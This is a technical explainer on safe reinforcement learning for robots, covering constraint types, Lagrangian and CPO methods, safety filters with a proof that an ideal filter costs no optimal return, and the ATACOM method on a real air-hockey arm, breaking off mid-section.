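# Whether robots can learn and act under hard safety constraints without losing performance

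## Safety constraints and how to measure what they cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns a task by trial and error. At every time step, the controller observes the *state* of the robot and its surroundings, such as joint angles, speeds and the distance to the nearest obstacle. It then chooses an *action*, such as a motor torque or a steering angle, and receives a *reward*, a number that is higher the more the action helped with the task. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and is now usually a neural network. A training algorithm adjusts the policy over many runs so that it collects more reward.

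The total reward that a policy collects over a run is its *return*, the usual measure of task performance. Most algorithms count later rewards for slightly less, by means of a discount factor γ just below 1, so the quantity they maximise for a policy π is

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce.

Nothing in this scheme keeps the robot from doing damage. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of an industrial arm that is learning to assemble a new product by trial and error and could break itself or the plant around it, or hurt people nearby. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds constraints, which are conditions the policy must meet even when breaking them would earn more reward. Constraints would seem to reduce performance, since a robot that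 may not touch a wall has to slow down before reaching it. It is much less clear how large the reduction is when the robot moves fast, and published results range from an almost total loss of return to no loss. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers mean by "safe" and in what they compare the safe robot with.

### What a constraint demands

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey of the field, rank constraints by how much they guarantee. The strictest is the *hard constraint*, a condition that must hold at every moment of every run:

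P(sₜ is safe for every t) = 1,

where sₜ is the state at step t. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, adopt this form on the ground that some failures are unacceptable even if they are rare.

A *probabilistic constraint* tolerates a small chance δ of failure:

P(sₜ is unsafe for some t) ≤ δ.

Here δ covers the whole run, while in Brunke and colleagues' version it covers each step, and the difference matters a good deal. If a robot makes 50 decisions a second and is safe with probability 99.9% at each one, and the steps are independent, about 63% of its 20-second runs will contain at least one unsafe moment.

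The third kind, the *expected-cost constraint*, is the most common in research and usually the most lenient. The designer assigns a cost cₜ to each step, for example 1 while the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and limits the average total:

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated test tasks for safe learning, uses a limit on expected cost of d = 25 per run. A policy can meet that limit with 25 steps of contact in every run, or with 250 steps in one run out of ten and none in the other nine. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that any particular run will stay within it.

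An expected-cost constraint can be used to enforce a probabilistic one, but it may reject robots that rarely fail. The chance that a run contains an unsafe step is never larger than the average number of unsafe steps per run, so if that average stays below 0.01, at most 1% of runs can fail. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use this inequality in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* to connect several of the seven formulations they catalogue. A low failure rate does not guarantee a low average, however. A robot that gets stuck against a wall for 50 steps in one run out of a hundred fails in only 1% of its runs, but it averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, so the limit of 0.01 would reject it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar one-way implication and states explicitly that the two formulations are not equivalent.

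Constraints also differ in when they must hold. For a policy trained in a simulator, it may be enough that the finished policy is safe at deployment, since simulated crashes do no damage. A robot that learns on real hardware needs *safe exploration*, which means obeying the constraints during learning too. Final scores can hide violations that occurred during training. On the CRAX task in which a simulated humanoid must walk without exceeding a speed limit, every constrained method that Tomilin and colleagues tracked ended training within its cost limit, but all except one had exceeded it earlier in training.

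### The constrained Markov decision process and the price of a limit

The standard mathematical model for an expected-cost constraint is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward, a cost and a limit d. The task is to find the policy with the highest J(π) among those with C(π) ≤ d.

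The usual way to solve it, the Lagrangian method, replaces the constraint by a penalty of adjustable size. The policy maximises

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

while a second rule adjusts the multiplier λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d)),

with α a small step size. When the policy overspends its cost limit, λ rises and unsafe behaviour becomes less attractive; when the policy has room to spare, λ falls. The constraint holds only once this process has settled, and before that the policy can swing well past the limit. Starting with a very large λ prevents the swings, but Achiam and colleagues found on simple simulated tasks that it could also cut return substantially.

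Their algorithm, *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), tries to stay close to the limit throughout training. At each update it uses data from the current policy to predict how a small change would affect return and cost. It then picks the change with the largest predicted gain in return that keeps the predicted cost within d and the new policy close to the old one. If an earlier step went wrong and no such change exists, it takes a step that only reduces cost. The predictions are approximate, so CPO can still exceed the limit, but Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far a single update can overshoot. Both methods exist because a fixed penalty is hard to choose. In one of the paper's tasks, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. The robot ran the circle and ignored the strip when the penalty weight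 was 1, and at a weight of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

At the optimum, and under standard regularity conditions, the multiplier λ also equals the marginal return from loosening the limit. If λ is 0.4, raising d from 25 to 26 increases the return by about 0.4 units. *CLAUSE* (2025), a paper on reasoning over knowledge graphs, calls this a "shadow price", and the mathematics is the same for a robot. A shadow price of zero means that the limit does not bind. This happened on the easiest level of two of the eight CRAX tasks, where even a policy trained without regard to cost ended within the limit.

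Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the best attainable return is a concave function of the cost limit, so each equal cut in the limit reduces that return by at least as much as the previous one. Tomilin and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained one Lagrangian method with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return far more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

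The multiplier is no longer a reliable measure of lost performance when the constraint is hard. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, which is impossible when the limit is zero violations. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that a problem with no permitted risk is equivalent to an unconstrained problem inside the region where safety is still possible, and that a high enough penalty makes every optimal controller stay there. But training may never reach an optimal controller, as the four-legged robot with a weight of 5 showed. For hard constraints, it is safer to measure lost performance directly, as the difference in return between policies.

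### Unavoidable and avoidable cost

Consider a robot that runs straight at a wall 2.5 m away and must not hit it. Its brakes deliver a deceleration of 5 m/s². A robot at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop with deceleration a, so its top safe speed is

v = √(2 × 5 × 2.5) = 5 m/s.

The constraint forbids only the collision, but to satisfy it the robot must also avoid states from which a collision is unavoidable. A robot 1 m from the wall and moving toward it at 5 m/s has not touched anything yet, but it will certainly crash. The states from which the robot can still stop in time form a *safe set*, meaning a set of states in which some controller can keep the robot forever without failure.

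Now suppose that the floor may be dusty, so the engineers design the controller for a braking deceleration of only 4 m/s². The permitted speed drops to √(2 × 4 × 2.5), or about 4.5 m/s. Suppose they also allow for a delay of 0.1 s between the command and the braking. The robot covers 0.1v metres in that time, so the speed limit v satisfies 0.1v + v²/8 = 2.5, which gives about 4.1 m/s.

If the robot could run at 6 m/s with no wall in the way, it has lost 1.9 m/s in all. If its true safe limit is 5 m/s, then 1 m/s of that is *unavoidable loss*, the gap between the best unconstrained policy and the best safe policy. No algorithm can recover it, because the wall and the brakes impose it. The other 0.9 m/s is *conservatism*, the speed lost by forbidding actions that would have been safe. The split depends on how much better the real brakes and delay are than the engineers assumed. If the delay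 is real and the brakes do deliver 5 m/s², the safe limit is about 4.5 m/s, so the unavoidable loss is nearly 1.5 m/s and conservatism accounts for a little over 0.4 m/s.

There is one more way to lose speed. Training may deliver a policy that runs at 3.6 m/s although the rule permits 4.1, simply because it has not found anything better. This is *incomplete learning*, and together with conservatism it makes up the *avoidable cost*. In terms of return:

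J(free) − J(trained) = [J(free) − J(safe)] + [J(safe) − J(rule)] + [J(rule) − J(trained)].

J(free) is the return of the best policy with no constraint, J(safe) that of the best policy that is truly safe, J(rule) that of the best policy the enforced rule allows, and J(trained) that of the policy that training produces. J(free) − J(safe) is the unavoidable loss, J(safe) − J(rule) is the loss from conservatism, and J(rule) − J(trained) is the loss from incomplete learning. If the rule is laxer than true safety, as an expected-cost limit can be, J(safe) − J(rule) may be negative, because the policy then gains return by being less safe than it should be.

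The three terms call for different remedies. The first, unavoidable loss, shrinks only when the robot or the task changes, for example through better brakes or a wall further away. Almost all the performance lost at the hardest level of the CRAX speed-limit task is unavoidable, because that level caps the humanoid at 0.71 m/s, half the speed it reaches without constraints. Conservatism shrinks when engineers know the system better. Brunke and colleagues note that conservatism usually makes control methods designed for the worst case perform poorly, and that data from the robot can narrow the range of disturbances the controller must prepare for. Conservatism also shrinks when a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to failure, intervenes less often while still preventing every failure.

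Incomplete learning can look like a performance loss caused by safety constraints. On a CRAX task in which a simulated robot pushes a block past hazards, three constrained methods earned between 25 and 34 units of reward. Tomilin and colleagues then lowered one setting, unrelated to safety, that limits how far the policy may change in one update, and all three methods rose to about 81. Without the second test, the constraint would have appeared to reduce the return by more than half. Some of the worst results in the literature may also reflect incomplete learning. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports tests on Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, with the constraints treated as hard. CPO and some Lagrangian methods reached higher safety on some of the harder tasks, but often with very low and mostly negative rewards. These rewards combine all three terms and do not show how well the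 best safe policy would have done.

### The choice of baseline

In practice nobody knows J(free), J(safe) or J(rule) for a real robot. Researchers instead compare their safe policy with another controller they can run, and the result depends heavily on which one they choose. The robot at 4.1 m/s is about a third slower than an unconstrained policy at 6 m/s. A policy trained with a penalty for collisions might also have settled at 4.1 m/s, in which case the safety constraint appears not to have reduced speed. A classical planner, a hand-designed controller that computes the robot's motion from a model, might assume braking of only 3 m/s² and run at 3.9 m/s, making the safe learner about 6% faster. If training began from a cautious policy at 2 m/s, the safe learner has doubled its speed. All four comparisons are correct, but only the first includes the unavoidable cost.

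Even the unconstrained baseline needs careful interpretation, since it can earn reward that no safe policy could reach. In one CRAX task, the unconstrained policy circles outside the permitted arena for the whole run. Elsewhere the gap is small. In one illustrated run of a task that involves driving to a series of goals, a constrained policy steered around most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, while an unconstrained policy drove straight through them and reached 33. On one of the two CRAX tasks where the limit does not bind, a constrained method even earned more than the unconstrained one. A constraint cannot raise the best possible return, so the baseline must have fallen short of its optimum there.

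A baseline trained with a penalty for violations has already given up some performance for safety, and papers do not always label it as penalty-trained. Oh and colleagues, for example, test their safety filter against a "standard" learner that has no explicit constraint. However, its run ends at the first violation, and losing all the reward it could still have earned acts as a penalty. If a safe method matches such a baseline, it loses no more performance than ordinary cautious training does. That is useful to know, but the comparison does not measure the performance loss that safety makes unavoidable.

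Percentage changes in return are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. In the CRAX task where a humanoid must walk under a low ceiling, the reward at each step is roughly the forward speed plus a constant 1. A humanoid that slows from 1.4 to 0.7 m/s therefore loses half its speed but only 29% of its return. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) divides the percentage drop in safety cost by the percentage drop in reward, so its ratio has the same problem. For a physical robot, lap times, speeds and success rates are easier to interpret than return, provided the safe controller and its baseline ran the same task on the same machine.

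## Safety filters: the proof that an ideal one costs nothing, tested on a simulated car

The design of a safety filter largely determines how much return the robot loses to conservatism. Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that with an ideal filter, the best policy a robot can learn is exactly as good as the best safe policy. Many researchers had believed that filtering always reduces performance, because it limits what the robot can try and disturbs learning. The team also trained a simulated car through two approximate filters, and the car matched or beat their baselines. The proof is short and convincing, but neither of the filters on the car meets the proof's assumptions.

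### How a filter works

At each time step the policy proposes an action, and the filter checks whether the robot could still avoid failure after taking it. If so, the filter passes the action to the motors unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes a safe action, which may be the acceptable action closest to the proposal or one from a *fallback policy*, a cautious controller designed only to avoid failure. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) find this structure in a range of methods that look quite different.

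The check has to look ahead, and one way to do this is with a *learned safety value*. Engineers define a margin g(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which turns negative at failure. The safety value Q(s, a) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it takes action a now and then does its best to stay safe. For a system without randomness it satisfies

Q(s, a) = min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) },

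where s′ is the next state. In words, the worst moment is either now or somewhere along the best continuation. Take the robot from the previous section, 2.5 m from a wall, with brakes that deliver 5 m/s². At 4 m/s it needs 1.6 m to stop, so the safety value of braking at once is 0.9 m. The filter accepts any action whose value exceeds a threshold and otherwise uses the fallback policy. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a neural network to satisfy this equation, with the signs reversed, from recorded experience. They do not treat the result as a formal certificate, because the network makes errors and the training discounts distant failures.

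A *rollout filter* instead simulates the proposed action, followed by the fallback policy's actions for a fixed number of steps. If the simulated robot reaches a state known to be permanently safe, such as a standstill, without failing on the way, the filter accepts the proposal. Otherwise the robot takes the fallback action. This means there is always a fallback plan that the simulator has already checked, so the robot never fails if the simulator is exact.

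A *control barrier function* is a function h of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, limit how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge h may drop quickly, and at the edge it may not drop at all. The filter picks the action closest to the proposal that satisfies this inequality:

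minimise ½‖a − a_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

For many robots this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every step.

For the robot and the wall, a suitable h is the distance left over after an emergency stop, h = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall and v the speed. With α(h) = kh, the inequality becomes a cap on the acceleration a:

a ≤ 5(kh/v − 1).

At 2.5 m and 4 m/s, h is 0.9 m. Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². With k = 2, the filter caps acceleration at −2.75 m/s², so the robot has to brake. With k = 10, the cap is +6.25 m/s², so the filter allows the proposed acceleration. When h reaches zero, the cap is −5 m/s², or full braking, for any k. A small k gives a smoother ride but forbids many safe actions.

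A poor choice of h reduces performance more. Engineers often model the robot as a point that can change its speed instantly, and use h = d. The rule is then v ≤ kd, and a robot moving at that limit has to decelerate at k²d. With k = 2, the rule allows 5 m/s at 2.5 m, but the robot would have to brake at 10 m/s², twice what it can manage. Its brakes are strong enough at that distance only if k is at most √2, which limits it to about 3.5 m/s where 5 m/s would have been safe.

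The fourth kind, the *model predictive filter*, searches for a new backup plan at every step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) write this as a search for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, and which satisfies the constraints in every state that disturbances might lead to. A rollout filter rejects a proposal when its one fallback policy fails, but a predictive filter may find another manoeuvre that works. To do so, it needs a model with known error bounds and enough computing power to finish the search in time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the state and something to fall back on when the optimisation fails.

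### The separation theorem

Oh and colleagues model the task as a *safety-critical Markov decision process*, which is the ordinary model of reinforcement learning plus a set of failure states that the robot must avoid with probability 1. Let Ω be the largest safe set. From any state outside Ω, every policy has some chance of failing. If a policy were certain to stay safe from such a state, adding all the states it visits to Ω would give a larger safe set, contradicting the definition of Ω.

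An action is safe in state s if every next state it could lead to lies in Ω. A *perfect filter* φ turns a proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a) and meets two conditions for every s in Ω:

- φ(s, a) is always a safe action;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

In the wall example, a perfect filter does nothing until the next action would leave the robot unable to stop before the wall, and then it brakes as hard as it must. The barrier filter with k = 2 is not perfect, because it brakes at 4 m/s when the robot could safely have accelerated a little longer.

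Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. In this *filtered* process the policy may propose anything, and the world responds to the filtered action:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

The theorem has three parts. First, every filtered run that starts in Ω stays there, however bad the policy is at that point in training. Second, a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one. Third, if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered process, then its return in the original process is within ε of the best safe policy's, as long as it runs through the same filter.

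The safety claim follows directly from the definition of the filter. Convergence carries over because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards. The main work is in the claim about return. The best return V(s) from a state in the filtered process satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] }.

As a runs over all actions, φ(s, a) runs over exactly the safe ones, because safe actions map to themselves and unsafe actions map to safe ones. The right-hand side is therefore equal to

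max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] },

which is the equation for the best safe policy. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are the same.

The proof holds even if the filter's replacement action is poor or far from the proposed one. The optimal policy can always propose the best safe action itself, and the filter then never intervenes. The choice of replacement therefore has no effect on the optimum, though it matters a great deal during learning.

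In the terms of the previous section, a perfect filter makes J(rule) equal to J(safe), so the loss from conservatism is zero. The loss from incomplete learning shrinks to zero only if training converges. The unavoidable loss, J(free) − J(safe), does not change.

The best safe policy also depends on which disturbances the engineers treat as possible. If they allow for a dusty floor, the theorem guarantees only the best return at the lower speed that such a floor permits, even if the floor is never dusty. If they describe the disturbances with a bell curve, which gives even very large pushes a tiny probability, there may be no safe actions. The theorem assumes that Ω is not empty, so in practice it applies to disturbances with a fixed upper limit.

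### The car in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium. The car has two driven wheels, a free-rolling rear wheel and a 16-beam distance sensor for each type of object. In the Goal task, it earns reward for getting closer to a fixed goal, with a bonus on arrival, and must not hit any of four pillars or cross a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle, again without crossing a wall.

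Oh and colleagues first trained a fallback policy and its safety value in simulation, then used them to build a value filter and a rollout filter. The rollout filter simulates the next 100 steps and accepts a proposal if the car can slow almost to a stop. The fallback policy had learned to slow down near obstacles, or to turn on the spot until the obstacles were out of view, although they had not trained it to stop.

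Oh and colleagues trained the task policy with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate the return each action leads to. They compared SAC with each filter to plain SAC and to constrained policy optimization (CPO). They ran every method with five random seeds, for 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

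| Method | Violations in training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout filter | None on either task | Level with plain SAC or better | Clearly the highest |
| SAC with value filter | Some, but fewer than both baselines | Nearly the same as with the rollout filter | Level with plain SAC or better |
| Plain SAC | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | Close to the filtered policies | Well below the rollout filter |
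| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower; catches up with longer training | Very little; with longer training, similar to plain SAC |

On Circle, the car also learned much faster with the rollout filter than with any other method. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because driving fast along the circle earns reward but also sends an untrained car into the wall. The filter prevents those crashes, so more of the training data comes from useful driving. On Goal, many of the shortest routes pass no obstacle, and the filter made much less difference to the speed of learning.

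The theorem shows only that a filter need not lower the best safe return. On Circle, the filtered agent outperformed plain SAC, which did not fully learn the task. Filtering can therefore improve performance in practice by making the task easier to learn.

The comparison with CPO is weaker evidence. SAC reuses old experience, while CPO learns only from data gathered by its current policy, so CPO would probably need more steps with or without constraints. CPO's networks were also smaller, with 64 neurons per layer compared with 256 for SAC.

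The zero violations cover only the task policy's training. The fallback policy and safety value had already trained for two million steps, 20 times as many as the task policy was allotted for Goal and about 13 times as many as for Circle. That is acceptable in a simulator, and one filter can serve many tasks as long as the robot and the hazards stay the same. A robot without a good simulator would need another source for those steps.

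Neither task shows how large the unavoidable loss is. Plain SAC is in effect a penalty-trained baseline, since a crash ends its run. The circle also lies entirely inside the wall, so even a car that ignored safety would gain little by crossing the wall.

### Why filters got a bad name

There was good reason for the older view that filtering harms learning. Gros and colleagues studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Suppose a car is heading for a pillar, and its critic estimates the value of driving almost straight on at 10, passing on the left at 8 and passing on the right at 3. Driving straight on is unsafe. If the proposed direction leans slightly to the right, the filter makes the car pass on the right, which is worth 3, even though passing on the left is worth 8. Gros and colleagues recommend instead choosing the safe action with the highest estimated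 value.

Gros and colleagues found a related problem in algorithms that improve a policy by calculating how a small change in its action would change the return. When the filter is active, it stops part of any change in the proposed action from reaching the motors. An algorithm that ignores this will generally adjust the policy in the wrong direction. They derive a correction, so their paper shows that a learner has to take the filter into account, not that filtering must reduce performance.

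In Oh and colleagues' set-up, the learner does this automatically, because the filter is part of the world it learns from. The critic learns that proposing to drive straight on is worth only 3, because it leads to a pass on the right, so the policy learns to propose passing on the left. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the critic on the executed action, since otherwise it credits outcomes to actions the robot never took. That warning applies when the critic is meant to evaluate physical actions, but in the filtered process it evaluates proposals, and each proposal does lead to the observed outcome.

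Learning can still be slow. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, prove that the best return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or the policy. They also describe a problem they call *action aliasing*. When the robot is 2.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s, the filter replaces proposals to coast, accelerate gently or accelerate hard with full braking, so all three earn the same reward. The critic's estimates are therefore flat across these actions and provide no signal for the policy to learn to propose braking.

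A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In tests by Markgraf and colleagues, this greatly improved one algorithm with a randomised policy on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, but slightly reduced its return on a navigation task where the best route runs close to obstacles. In principle the penalty need not lower the optimum, because a policy that proposes the best safe action itself is never penalised. But a policy that adds random noise to its actions will sometimes be penalised near the boundary, however good it is, and may learn to stay away from it.

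The best-known complaint about filters is *chattering*. A policy that doesn't account for the filter proposes an unsafe action, the filter overrides it, the robot moves back from the boundary, and the policy proposes the same action again. As a result, the robot alternates between speeding up and braking near the boundary. One earlier solution, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) calls filter-aware motion planning, gave the planner a prediction of what the filter would do. Oh and colleagues reply that the policy doesn't need this prediction. If it trains with the filter in place, it learns to avoid any overrides that reduce its reward.

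Later experiments support this reply. Zhang and colleagues trained a car on a Circle task through their learned filter and got a return of 19.20. When they trained the policy without the filter and used the filter only to correct the policy's actions, the return fell to 8.96. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to two-player games and tested it with simulated four-legged robots that race to each other's end of a small field. The policy trained through the filter won 76.5% of its games and stayed safe in 90.0%. A policy trained with a penalty for violations, and given the same filter only afterwards, stayed safe in 89.2% but won only 53.5%. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower win rate to frequent overrides.

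The reply is incomplete because the theorem only concerns return. A policy that switches rapidly between throttle and brake can wear out the gearbox and still be optimal if the reward does not count wear. To prevent this, the designer has to include smoothness in the reward or choose a filter that intervenes gradually, such as a control barrier function.

### How much an imperfect filter loses

The theorem assumes a perfect filter, and for most robots nobody can build one. Standard numerical methods can compute the largest safe set for systems with up to about six continuous state variables, but the car's policy receives 40 measurements on Circle and 72 on Goal. The value filter approximated the set with a neural network and did not prevent every violation, even though Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the best one. Wu and colleagues also used a learned filter, and their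 four-legged robots failed in about one game in ten. They list guarantees for imperfect filters as an open question.

The rollout filter was safe but not perfect either, because it rejects a good action whenever its fallback policy cannot stop the car within 100 steps. The proof's reasoning still applies to such a filter if it leaves permitted actions unchanged and replaces every rejected action with a permitted one. The best filtered policy then achieves J(rule), the best performance the filter's rule allows, and any loss comes only from good actions the rule rejects.

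Zhang and colleagues measured that conservatism on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A point moves along a line with a maximum acceleration of 1 and must stay between −1 and 1, but the reward draws it toward −2 and 2. The researchers trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), another standard algorithm, and tested them from starting states where the point could stay within its limits.

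| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO through a filter built from the exact solution | −219.40 | 100% |
| PPO through a learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| PPO with the learned filter left out of its training | −230.45 | 97.52% |
| PPO through a simplified barrier function, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO through a simplified barrier function, bold setting | −187.46 | 0% |

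This is the clearest confirmation of the theorem so far. The policy lost 0.03 units against the true optimum with a near-ideal filter and about 1.3 with a learned one. The simplified barrier function leaves out the limit on acceleration, as the rule v ≤ kd does in the wall example. With its cautious setting the policy lost 22 units, and with its bold setting it scored higher than the best safe controller only because it broke the constraint in every run. All the safe rows still include the unavoidable loss, because a safe controller loses at least 1 unit at every step, while an unconstrained one could park at 2 and lose nothing more.

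General formulas give much less information than such measurements. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) considers a finished policy that does not adapt to its filter, and proves that the filter lowers its return by at most

√2 γε√δ / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest amount by which any single action can be better or worse than the policy's average, and δ measures how far the filter shifts the policy's action probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400. If the reward is between 0 and 1 at each step, the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless the filter rarely intervenes.

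The car was also an easy case. The walls, pillars and goal never moved between runs, so the safety value had to cover only one layout per task. The car could stop at any time, and nothing could hit it once it had stopped. Stopping would not be enough to keep a car safe if other vehicles could drive into it. A drone cannot cut its motors in mid-air and a humanoid cannot freeze in mid-stride, so filters for drones and barrier functions for humanoids have to keep them safe in other ways.

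Finally, the rollout filter tested each action in a simulator that matched the car's world exactly. On a physical robot, the simulator's predictions would be slightly wrong at every step, so engineers would have to either add a safety margin, which brings back some conservatism, or accept that the filter will sometimes fail.

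## Air hockey: a robot arm that improves on the real table

Air hockey exposes small modelling errors quickly because a shot a few degrees off misses the goal. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) trained an industrial arm on a real table for about 24 hours, with constraints on its joints, elbow, wrist and mallet. Its success rate rose from 12% to 71%, and constraint violations stayed close to zero. They did not run an unconstrained policy on the robot, so the constraints' effect on performance has to be inferred from simulations, another planner and a competition.

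### How ATACOM makes every action safe

The method, ATACOM (short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold"), changes the policy's controls so that every setting keeps the robot within its limits. A safety filter, by contrast, lets the policy output any motor command and replaces the unsafe ones. With ATACOM, the policy can try random actions, as reinforcement learning requires, and engineers don't have to design a fallback policy.

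The construction starts by writing each limit as an inequality k(s) ≤ 0. Suppose a mallet slides on the table, x is its position across the table, and there is a rail at x = 0 with the table on the negative side. The limit is then k = x ≤ 0. The next step adds a *slack variable* μ ≥ 0, which measures the room that is left:

k(s) + μ = 0.

For the mallet, μ is the distance to the rail. The pairs (s, μ) that satisfy this equation form a surface called the *constraint manifold*. A state s is safe exactly when (s, μ) is on this surface for some μ ≥ 0, so the robot is safe as long as it stays on the surface.

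To stay on a surface, a point has to move along it. At each point, the directions that run along the surface form its *tangent space*. ATACOM treats the slack as if it had a motor of its own:

dμ/dt = α(μ)w,

where w is a virtual command and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The slack's motor gets weaker as the slack shrinks, so with a bounded w the slack never reaches zero in finite time. The robot itself follows

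ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)u,

where u is the motor command and f is the *drift*, the motion that would happen without any command. The point (s, μ) moves along the surface when k + μ does not change, which requires

ψ + J·(u, w) = 0.

Here ψ is the rate at which drift alone changes k, and the matrix J describes how strongly the commands u and w change k + μ. ATACOM solves this equation with

(u, w) = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + Ba.

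The policy can choose any action a. The columns of B are the directions in which J has no effect (JB = 0), so the term Ba moves the point only along the surface. The term −J⁺ψ cancels the drift, using the pseudoinverse J⁺ to find the smallest command that does so. Liu and colleagues apply this term only when the drift is pushing the robot toward a limit. In the remaining term, c = k + μ measures how far the point has left the surface, and λ sets how strongly the controller corrects it. This term is zero while the constraint holds. The robot executes u, and w has no physical effect.

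For the mallet, assume that the commands set its velocity directly, so there is no drift. The formula then reduces to

v_x = a_x · α(μ)/√(1 + α(μ)²) and v_y = a_y.

Motion along the rail is unaffected, but motion across the table slows as the mallet nears the rail. For air hockey, Liu and colleagues used α(μ) = exp(βμ) − 1, with β = 2 and distances in metres. A command to move toward the rail at 1 m/s then produces 0.99 m/s at 1 m from the rail, 0.86 m/s at 50 cm, 0.22 m/s at 10 cm and 0.02 m/s at 1 cm.

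This changes actions that were already safe, so it is not a perfect filter in the sense of the previous section. The arm receives 50 commands a second, so a mallet 10 cm from the rail that moved toward it at 1 m/s for one step would travel only 2 cm, and in this idealised model it could then stop. But if the policy's commands cannot exceed 1 m/s, ATACOM never lets the mallet move that fast at that distance. The size of β controls how conservative ATACOM is. With β = 10, the mallet could approach at 0.86 m/s from 10 cm.

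Liu and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated point robot that had to drive around a round obstacle to a target. The robot never hit the obstacle during training at any setting. It earned more reward with larger values of β, and more with an exponential α than with a linear one. With the most cautious setting, a linear α and β = 0.3, it did not reach the target in the allotted time. But if β is too large, the surface bends so sharply that the robot drifts off it between commands unless the controller runs faster, and the matrix calculations become numerically unstable.

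### What the guarantee assumes

The safety proof requires a model of how the robot responds to commands. The constraints must also be differentiable, so they can't have sharp corners, although a smooth function such as a neural network can often approximate constraints that do. Finally, some command must always satisfy the equation, which fails if more limits become active at once than the robot has independent commands. A seven-jointed arm, for example, can be at the edge of at most seven limits at once.

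Even with enough joints, the required command may be stronger than the motors can deliver. This problem is most serious when commands set accelerations, because a position limit must then become a limit on position and speed together. For a robot approaching a wall at distance d, the simplest such limit is the rule v ≤ kd from the previous section, which could require twice the braking the robot had. Liu and colleagues say that designing constraints that respect motor limits is an open problem.

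The proof also assumes continuous time, while a real controller acts in steps. If the model's error is bounded, the theory guarantees only that constraint violations are bounded too. On hardware, then, ATACOM satisfies its hard constraints only to within a small error.

### A day of practice

The robot was a KUKA iiwa 14, a seven-joint arm that held a mallet. The policy chose a speed for each joint 50 times a second, and a lower-level controller turned these speeds into torques. ATACOM enforced 21 constraints: 14 on the joint angles, five that kept the mallet at table height and inside the edges, and two that kept the elbow and wrist off the table. The reward favoured reaching the puck and scoring, with a small bonus for a fast puck.

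Training from scratch would have taken 3 million steps, or more than 100 hours on the real table, so Liu and colleagues first trained the policy in simulation with SAC. It scored on 87% of its shots in simulation but only 12% on the real table. It still hit the puck hard, but the arm did not follow the policy's commands exactly and the puck did not slide as the simulator predicted.

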